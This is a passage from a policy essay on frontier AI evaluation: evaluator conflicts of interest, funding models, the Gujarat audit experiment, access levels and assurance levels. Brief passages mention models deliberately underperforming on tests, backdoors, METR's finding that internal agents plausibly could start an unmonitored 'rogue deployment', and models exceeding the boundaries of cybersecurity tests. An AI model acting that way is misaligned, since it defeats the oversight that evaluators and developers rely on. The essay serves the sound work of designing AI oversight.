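**Past jobs.** AEF-1's employment question covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a competitor. Someone who left the developer on Friday and began evaluating it on Monday could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal PNAS, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He is right about the wording, and his examples show that the gap matters in practice. A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which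 covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the earlier job. A former OpenAI consultant contributed to its safety documentation for GPT-4o and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of the same model. The consultant had worked on persuasion and the evaluation was about mental health, so this isn't a clear case of someone reviewing their own work, but readers should still have been able to find out about the earlier role easily.

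Bak-Coleman's example of a job offer is more complicated. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment of the company in November 2026. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate, and METR disclosed the discussions in the assessment itself, which is Bak-Coleman's source. The general duty in section 2.4 covers a possible job even though the specific question doesn't. Asking also about past work, consulting and job discussions would fix the checklist, but it would not settle whether disclosure is enough. An accounting firm in this position would have to consider taking the person off the audit.

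Section 2.2 prohibits the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't prohibit the developer's competitors from doing so. Bak-Coleman observes that OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking that section. A competitor's equity stake would have to be disclosed. He cites Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, but he accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it.

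His reading of section 2.2 is correct, but the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter partly closed this gap by saying that no frontier company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. The letter doesn't define ownership, so it is unclear whether a small stake, such as a typical venture investment, would count. The simplest fix would be to extend section 2.2 to competitors and set a maximum stake.

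**Family and friends.** Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and starts an organisation to evaluate it. He says no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch this. A careful evaluator would still disclose it under section 2.4, since it is an obvious potential conflict. Accounting rules don't automatically prohibit an auditor's sibling from owning shares in a client either, but an auditor who knows about the shares must treat them as a threat to independence and assess how serious it is. AEF-1 would come closer to that standard if it asked about close relatives. Friendships are harder to put on a checklist because there is no clear point at which a colleague becomes a friend.

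**Future access.** The invented founder also worries about not being invited back after a harsh evaluation. Bak-Coleman is largely right that AEF-1 can't deal with this pressure. Disclosure does little because almost every evaluator that needs a developer's permission has the same worry. The AEF letter calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Refusing to readmit an evaluator because of its findings seems to count as retaliation, but a developer can usually give another reason.

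Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR, for example, depends on donations. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the structure would still damage public trust, and he asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspected those companies.

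His point about appearance is fair, but his evidence maps connections and doesn't show that a donor has changed a finding. Accountants allow clients to pay their auditors directly, and a donor with AI shares is a more distant influence than that. Banning every such donor would be impractical, because anyone with a broad stock market fund owns shares in AI developers. Requiring evaluators to name major donors and disclose those donors' large, known stakes in AI companies would be much more practical.

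### A worked example

Suppose a testing firm is about to test a developer's new model. The firm earns 40% of its income from that developer, all of it for evaluations. Its lead evaluator left the developer six months ago and still owns shares in it.

| Rules | 40% of income | Lead's shares | Lead's recent job |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Prohibited only if it gives the developer financial control; otherwise a potential conflict to disclose | A potential conflict to disclose | Missed by the employment question; covered by the general duty to disclose |
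| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Allowed if payment doesn't depend on findings, with disclosure and mitigation | Disclosure and mitigation | Disclosure and mitigation |
| Brundage and colleagues | Disclosure, with a search for other ways to pay | Disclosure at least | Prohibited if the cooling-off period is longer than six months |
| International code for accountants | Review after two years above 15%; normally resignation after five | Prohibited | Prohibited if the lead was a director or officer, or had significant influence over the accounts, in the period under audit |

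The shares are the easiest problem to solve, because the lead could sell them or hand the project to a colleague. Accountants' rules would prohibit the shares, and Anthropic's criterion would rule out an evaluator who held them. Under AEF-1, the firm could disclose the shares and leave the lead in charge.

The accountants' rule on past employment needs some adaptation, because a company's accounts cover a fixed period, while an AI model may take a long time to develop. A lead who left the developer six months ago may have worked on the new model, its training data or the developer's tests of it. A sensible version of the rule would bar leads from evaluating anything they had helped to build or test, however long ago they left. It would work better alongside a cooling-off period than in place of one, because people can stay loyal to former colleagues whose current work they had no part in.

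If the lead in the example gave the shares to a sister and began discussing a return to the developer, AEF-1's checklist would have no specific question about either fact. The firm would still have a general duty to disclose, but it would have to recognise the conflicts without being prompted. An accountant in the lead's position would have to report the job discussions to the firm and consider the sister's shares.

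The firm's income from the developer is the hardest problem. If the firm earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it comes from the developer. To reduce that share to 15% without giving up the contract, the firm would have to increase its other income from $6 million to about $22.7 million. To reduce it to 10%, the firm would need $36 million in other income, six times what it has now. The firm could instead accept less work from the developer, but if its other income stayed at $6 million, a 15% limit would allow only about $1.06 million from the developer.

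Anthropic's criterion against financial dependence would probably exclude the firm, although it doesn't specify a percentage. AEF-1 would allow the work unless the income amounted to control. The lead could sell the shares and step aside, and the firm could disclose everything else, but its managers would still know that a harsh report might cost the firm 40% of its income.

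## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

In the auditee-pays model, the company under review selects and pays its reviewer. Financial auditors and credit rating agencies usually work this way, and so do many AI evaluators. A common safeguard is to fix the fee in advance so that it doesn't depend on the findings. This removes the most direct incentive to favor the client, but the evaluator may still want to please the client to win another contract.

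### Why a fixed fee can still reward leniency

Suppose a developer pays a testing firm $1 million a year for one test. After an ordinary report, the developer has a 90% chance of renewing the contract, so the firm can expect nine more contracts on average. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 60%, and later renewals go back to 90%, the firm can expect only six more. The firm earns this year's fee either way, but the harsh report reduces its expected future revenue by $3 million.

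When a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient even if nobody at the developer threatens it. Other developers can also read a critical report and hire someone more lenient. If they compare prices too, an evaluator that does less work can undercut one that tests properly.

The fear of losing access to the next model has the same effect, even on evaluators that take no money.

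An evaluator's need for a good reputation can discourage it from favoring the developer that pays it, because a developer that wants to convince its customers or a regulator needs an evaluator they believe. Evidence from other industries suggests that this isn't enough. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

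### How evaluators are funded now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

METR is funded mainly by donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. But they give it "significant free tokens," so it can run their models without paying. This is worth real money to a group that gives AI agents long tasks, and a developer could stop providing it. Elizabeth Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives in an earlier fundraising post for the group, *ElizabethBarnes’s quick takes*. At that time, METR would accept donations from AI company employees as long as they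 weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

Donations can create other ties. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn has also given $600,000 to Epoch AI, the non-profit behind FrontierMath. Epoch's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its grants since 2022 total about $48 million, roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount. Epoch also does paid work, for which it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do. Coefficient Giving could probably threaten Epoch's survival by withdrawing its funding, which no developer could do by cancelling a contract.

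Such donors could bias an evaluator in either direction. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer reassuring results, while one who worries about AI might prefer alarming ones. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Anton Leicht points out that the same sources often fund evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for more evaluation. He also argues that the press, and sometimes developers, reward dramatic findings about what a model can do. He proposes that evaluators be strictly commercial and work for government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the testing business.

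According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price for its work, never accepts pay that depends on the outcome, and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't take part in its evaluation. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. It had raised money from investors and was building tools to monitor AI coding agents, which it would offer first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. Apollo has set up a separate product team and reserved board seats for directors who are allowed to put the mission first. But it could still evaluate a developer that buys its products, and its published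 rule on grants and investments doesn't cover product sales.

Taxpayers fund government institutes. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had far less money than the UK institute.

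### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in air and water.

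The system's rules included several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for false reporting. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants, auditors and the state regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the results were unreliable. Among plants that reported what they paid for an audit, the average was 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

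Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly put 233 plants under a new system in 2009 and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
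- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

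| Late in the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent readings showed that 59% did. Most of the invented readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some continued, as the remaining gap between 39% and 14% shows.

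Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system. The same firms behaved differently when the incentives changed, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system's group. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened to close or cut off power to more than 70% of plants that exceeded the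 limit tenfold, but fewer than 10% of those that exceeded it by less than half.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They describe these figures as far from definitive.

### What Gujarat can't tell AI regulators

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The bonus for accuracy may have had an effect, since reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, after falling during the first year. But every plant in the group got the bonus at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

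Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not backchecked can keep the extra money without doing better work. Backchecks have less effect if the plant still picks the auditor, because a reputation for leniency remains valuable. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the work may skip the measurements. This reasoning is plausible and counts against copying only the cheapest part. The experiment also lasted just two years, and the researchers warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

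Auditors and backcheckers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same technology, so a large and systematic gap between their readings suggested dishonesty. In AI testing, however, two honest evaluators can get different results because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities. A bonus for agreeing with the checker could also discourage evaluators from trying new methods, which are a large part of what outsiders contribute.

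The drop in pollution also depended on a regulator willing to shut plants down. Leicht complained that AI companies released models despite worrying test results and that evaluators rarely recommended for or against a release. Honest reports would probably change developers' behaviour less if the reports had no consequences.

### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) makes the proposal closest to Gujarat's central pool. Frontier AI companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of what each spends on capital investment in general-purpose AI. For the biggest companies, that came to between about $10 million and $50 million each, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Five such companies would raise $50 million to $250 million. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators,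 and rotate them after a set period. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society.

A shared fund would stop one developer from punishing an evaluator by taking its business elsewhere. However, the companies that pay into the fund share an interest in tests that don't delay their products, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, should convene the founding members. Koivula and Tlaie also want sanctions for companies that retaliate against evaluators, but these would be hard to enforce through a voluntary fund, since an unhappy company can stop paying. A compulsory levy, one of the options that Brundage and colleagues list, would fix that problem but would require a law.

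A regulator could also assign evaluators directly, by lottery or by its own choice. This is the part of the Gujarat reform that most clearly takes power away from the company under review. Illinois instead leaves the hiring to large developers. Its law on frontier AI requires them to "annually retain a third party" for an audit, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

The main difficulty with a lottery is the small number of evaluators. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could all do roughly the same job. In AI, a group that specialises in biological weapons can't fill in for one that studies deception, so a draw for a particular test might have only two or three candidates. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of longer than a year in fields where getting to know a client takes a lot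 of work. Longer assignments seem sensible for AI too, although they give the evaluator more time to grow friendly with the developer's staff.

### Licensed private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would oversee. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a similar model with what it calls independent verification organisations, and several American bills have adopted that model.

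Supporters think private specialists can keep up with AI better than legislators can. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* makes this argument and adds the familiar one that industry can't be trusted to evaluate itself. The policy writer Dean Ball favours an opt-in version, described in *Liability for Misuse of Models*, in which certified developers get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. That protection gives developers equally strong reasons to seek a certificate and to look for the verifier who will grant one most easily.

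*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects mainly that under most certification plans, developers would select and pay the organisations that certify them. These organisations would compete for the developers' business, although competition is supposed to make them better verifiers.

The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if someone regularly checks the verifier's work. Supporters can fairly point out that a verifier would lose its licence if it became too lenient, which would hurt it far more than losing one client. But Gujarat's auditors faced the same penalty, and under the old system 29% of their readings were still false reports of compliance. Checking is especially hard when the government is trying to prevent a rare catastrophe, because a careless verifier and a careful one could have identical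 records for years.

### Insurance

AI Frontiers proposes instead requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's dangers has to pay for the resulting harm, so it wants an accurate test. It could hire the evaluators itself, or charge more to developers that refuse a thorough evaluation. Brundage and colleagues also see insurers as natural clients for auditors, for the same reason.

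An insurer can sometimes consider a wider range of harms than its customers do. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from that protection because it pays fewer claims.

Insurers have so far shown limited interest in the job, and some have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies a lack of data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. Insurers can't price the risk well without this data, and CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents to provide it.

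Catastrophes are harder for insurance to address. An insurer with $5 billion in assets can lose at most $5 billion, whether the harm comes to $5 billion or $500 billion, so it has little financial reason to care about the difference, which matters a great deal to the public. The insurer's incentives are also limited by liability law, since it pays nothing for harm that no court attributes to the developer.

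CSIS suggests preparing a federal backstop for the largest losses, modelled on American nuclear insurance. Cristian Trout (2024) would go further and have the government insure developers directly. Every developer above a certain level of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, priced according to risk. Trout prefers this to having the government back private insurers because it lets the government influence developers' incentives itself. He recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which adjusts computing power for better algorithms. Compute is easy to measure but only roughly indicates danger, and a fee based on it alone would charge a careful developer as much as a reckless one. The government would still need good evaluations to set a better price.

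### Government testers and inspectors

A government can avoid the auditee-pays problem by testing models with its own staff, as the UK AI Security Institute does. The institute's budget doesn't depend on developers, but ministers can cut it or steer the institute away from inconvenient subjects. Government institutes also have to recruit from the same small group of researchers as the companies. Barnes described how hard it was for METR to compete with AI companies' pay, and civil service salaries are unlikely to make recruiting easier. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly so that governments don't have to provide all the necessary expertise and speed.

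Their own proposal, the "auditor of auditors", would leave developers free to hire and pay the auditors it inspects. It would make a dishonest report riskier for the auditor, much as the backchecks did in Gujarat. The proposal is politically easier than reassigning every contract. Duflo and colleagues note that when Congress set up the accounting equivalent in 2002, it left out the mandatory rotation of auditors that three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported.

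The inspectors would need to repeat the auditors' measurements, not just read their paperwork. Most of Gujarat's false readings looked plausible, and only a second measurement exposed them. In AI, a second measurement requires the developer to keep the version of the model that the auditor tested and let the inspectors use it. The inspectors would also need to be at least as skilled as the auditors, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field has only a few hundred full-time specialists.

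They don't recommend any particular payment model, because there is so little evidence on the alternatives. That caution is reasonable, but the Gujarat results support having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, and repeating a random share of the tests. A compulsory levy could pay for both. Any of these systems would work better if evaluators also had a legal right of access.

| Model | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can dismiss the evaluator |
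|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Donor-funded evaluator | The evaluator offers and the developer agrees | Donors, with free model use from developers | Donors can stop funding; the developer can refuse access |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers jointly | The fund |
| Assignment by regulator or lottery | The regulator or chance | A central pool or levy | The regulator |
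| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer can switch; the government can revoke the licence |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer, though the developer may be able to change insurers |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | The government |
| Inspection of auditors | The developer, from accredited auditors | The developer | The developer can switch; the inspecting body can revoke accreditation |

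## How much must an outside reviewer be allowed to see and publish?

The developer decides which version of an unreleased model to share, for how long and with which documents, no matter who pays the evaluator. The report often needs the developer's approval too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that developers agree to outside evaluations voluntarily, so they can refuse if they dislike an evaluator's terms. They also warn that a badly drafted legal duty to accept evaluations could reverse this imbalance of power and leave developers' models poorly protected.

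Outside reviewers often have little time to test a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run the tests they already have and find obvious problems, but they rarely have time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. During a longer review, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version reviewers test may differ from the one it releases.

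### What each kind of access can support

Researchers usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, or train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator see all of the model's internals and experiment on them.

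| What the evaluator can use | What this can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | What ordinary users can get the model to do, and whether particular attacks beat its safeguards | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | Whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or just refuses to use it | Abilities that the evaluator's prompts don't draw out |
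| Raw reasoning, word probabilities and further training | Signs of deliberate underperformance, more precise scores, and abilities that safety training has hidden | Behaviour that leaves traces only in the model's internals |
| Full model internals | Hidden behaviour and weaknesses that prompting would probably miss | Whether the company follows its own rules |
| Documents and staff interviews | Whether the company ran the tests it describes and acted on them | Anything the company left out of its records |

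The label "black-box" covers several of these arrangements. Charnock and colleagues apply it to an evaluator who gets a version without safeguards and can read the model's raw reasoning, and also to one who gets neither. The difference matters because a model's refusal to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't show whether it knows how, and someone may later find a way around the refusal.

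Seeing a model's word probabilities helps an evaluator detect rare answers. Suppose a model gives a particular one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it, while one who can see the probabilities can read the 0.1% figure directly.

The case for white-box access rests mostly on experiments with models whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026. They propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine black-, grey- and white-box access with increasing amounts of information. AL1 might suit a minor update and AL2 a significantly more capable model. They think developers could offer AL2 now.

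More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. A full description of the training data won't help much in finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, if the evaluator can only send prompts. Prompting a model, however extensively, doesn't show how a company monitors its own AI agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises one conclusion, that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. METR couldn't have judged this from the public versions of the models alone.

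### The security case against deep access

Developers have good reasons to limit access. The most advanced models cost at least tens of millions of dollars to train, and a thief who copied one could run it without its safeguards. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Researchers have even used word probabilities from a commercial model to work out secret details of its architecture.

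The most systematic account of these dangers comes from Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts, including developers and evaluators. Their access-risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps significantly, and "low" that it helps only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

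| Access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading model internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing model internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | High |
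| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a project ends make every other kind of access more dangerous.

The matrix is a good checklist, but it doesn't measure the extra risk of admitting an evaluator. Anyone can send prompts to a released model and try to get past its safeguards, so the "high" rating in the first row is a weak reason to turn an evaluator away, though a much better reason for caution with an unreleased model. The ratings are also expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real-world examples don't involve evaluators.

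Honest evaluators can cause security problems too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. Some of these tests deliberately use weaker safeguards to measure what a model can do. A confidentiality agreement can't contain a model, so these evaluators need secure test environments as well as trustworthy staff.

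To limit the risks of giving evaluators access, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators study the model's internals through a controlled interface. It can also give them accounts that expire automatically, or ask them to read sensitive documents on site. Charnock and colleagues think such measures would probably deal with most of the risk, although they take up staff time. Strict security requirements could also favour large firms over small non-profits that can't afford to meet them.

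### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits, which are separate from Charnock and colleagues' access levels despite the similar abbreviations. A high assurance level reflects confidence in the audit's findings, and an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
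|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
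| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

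An AAL-1 audit usually takes from a few weeks to a few months and examines one system, mostly through black-box access. Brundage and colleagues estimate its cost at $300,000 to $600,000. They considered it feasible in January 2026 and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.

AAL-2 takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor gets grey-box access, interviews staff in several departments, repeats a sample of the company's own tests, and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommended this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies and expected it to be feasible by early to mid-2026, given some investment. METR's work with the four companies had some of the breadth of AAL-2 because it covered internal models and monitoring.

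At AAL-3, auditors stay for years, have white-box access to every model, and may examine anything in the company. AAL-4 adds several independent teams, unannounced inspections, and checks on the computer chips. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. They estimate that either level would cost several million dollars a year, though these estimates are very uncertain. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay, which would rule out many commercial evaluators' current arrangements.

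### Checking one claim at each level

Suppose a developer announces, "We tested every model we use internally." The claim matters because companies use their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before any public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Anthropic staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

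An auditor first has to define "model" and "tested." A company may have dozens of experimental versions of one model, and "tested" could mean a month spent looking for dangerous abilities or an afternoon running a standard benchmark. Here, "model" includes every retrained version that staff use, and "tested" means put through the full set of safety tests in the company's own policy.

At AAL-1, the auditor would test one model and ask the company about the rest. The auditor could report that this model had been through the required tests and that the company stated in writing that the others had too, but couldn't confirm that every model had been tested.

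At AAL-2, the auditor could ask for a list of internal models and check the test records for some of them. If the list has 20 models and the company never tested two of them, an auditor who picks five at random has about a 55% chance of missing both (15/20 × 14/19). Checking ten reduces that chance to 24%. Even checking all 20 would not reveal a model missing from the list. Interviews and records of computing use might reveal one, as long as nobody was trying hard to hide it.

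At AAL-3, the auditor checks the list of models itself by comparing the time available on the company's chips with the work that its records explain. If the records account for only 93% of that time, the auditor has to find out whether the chips spent the rest idle, on failed runs or on an unlisted model. However, a lightly retrained version of an existing model might use too little computing power for this comparison to reveal. Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-3 finding covers only training runs above an agreed size. An accurate AAL-3 report might therefore confirm only that the company tested every model from a major training run, which is a narrower claim than the company made.

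AAL-4 is meant to catch smaller hidden runs, even by a company determined to cheat. Few readers need that much certainty about today's models. For most purposes, it would be more useful if the company published a precise claim that an AAL-2 auditor could check.

### Why evaluators need privacy too

If a developer can read an evaluator's questions, it can train its next model on them or use them to choose which trial version to release, as critics feared with FrontierMath. Some questions about weapons or hacking are also too dangerous to share widely. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs information that the other has good reason to keep private.

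Test methods can be as sensitive as test questions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose software recognised official emissions tests from signs such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position, and weakened the car's pollution controls at other times. Knowing the test procedure in detail made this easier. An AI developer that wanted to cheat wouldn't need to detect the test, since it usually knows when evaluators are at work and runs the model on its own servers.

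The developer can also record every question sent to those servers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers evaluators "zero-data retention where needed", but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. Brundage and colleagues want developers to commit not to view, keep or train on test material without consent. They also suggest adding canary data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether a model has trained on the test. Canary data won't reveal whether an engineer read the questions and adjusted the model by hand.

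Security measures can make it harder to keep a test secret from the developer. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing their patterns of questions to prevent theft, but these logs would show the developer what is in the test. A neutral intermediary could check the logs instead and tell the developer only about suspicious activity. Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment designed to run the evaluator's test on the developer's model while protecting both sides' data. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

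An evaluator that keeps its methods secret from the developer may miss problems the developer could have helped it find. After METR's early audit of an Anthropic model, Anthropic staff said they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues respond that developers can still help by giving evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators then spend some of their time rediscovering what the developer already knows. An evaluator could also develop its methods openly with the developer on practice questions and keep the real test questions private.

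### Who controls the report

Developers rarely publish their contracts with evaluators, but OpenAI released excerpts from some of its own in November 2025. Under these contracts, evaluators can use their work for non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval to publish anything. The contracts treat the evaluator's own results and the contract terms as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit it to those two reasons for refusing approval. METR, Apollo Research and others have published reports after such reviews.

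Under the contract, the outputs of any version that OpenAI hasn't released are also confidential. This restriction may end for an ordinary model when OpenAI releases it, but OpenAI is unlikely ever to release a version without safeguards. The results that reveal the most about a model's dangerous abilities could therefore stay confidential the longest.

The four companies that worked with METR had a more limited kind of control. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in public, according to METR's announcement (in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*). At the top of the public report, METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text says otherwise. This is an easy and useful safeguard because readers who can't see what is missing still know whether METR thinks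 it matters.

Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors and respond to draft findings, with its objections on record. The board would get the full report. The company could publish a summary, but the auditor would have to confirm that it was fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions.

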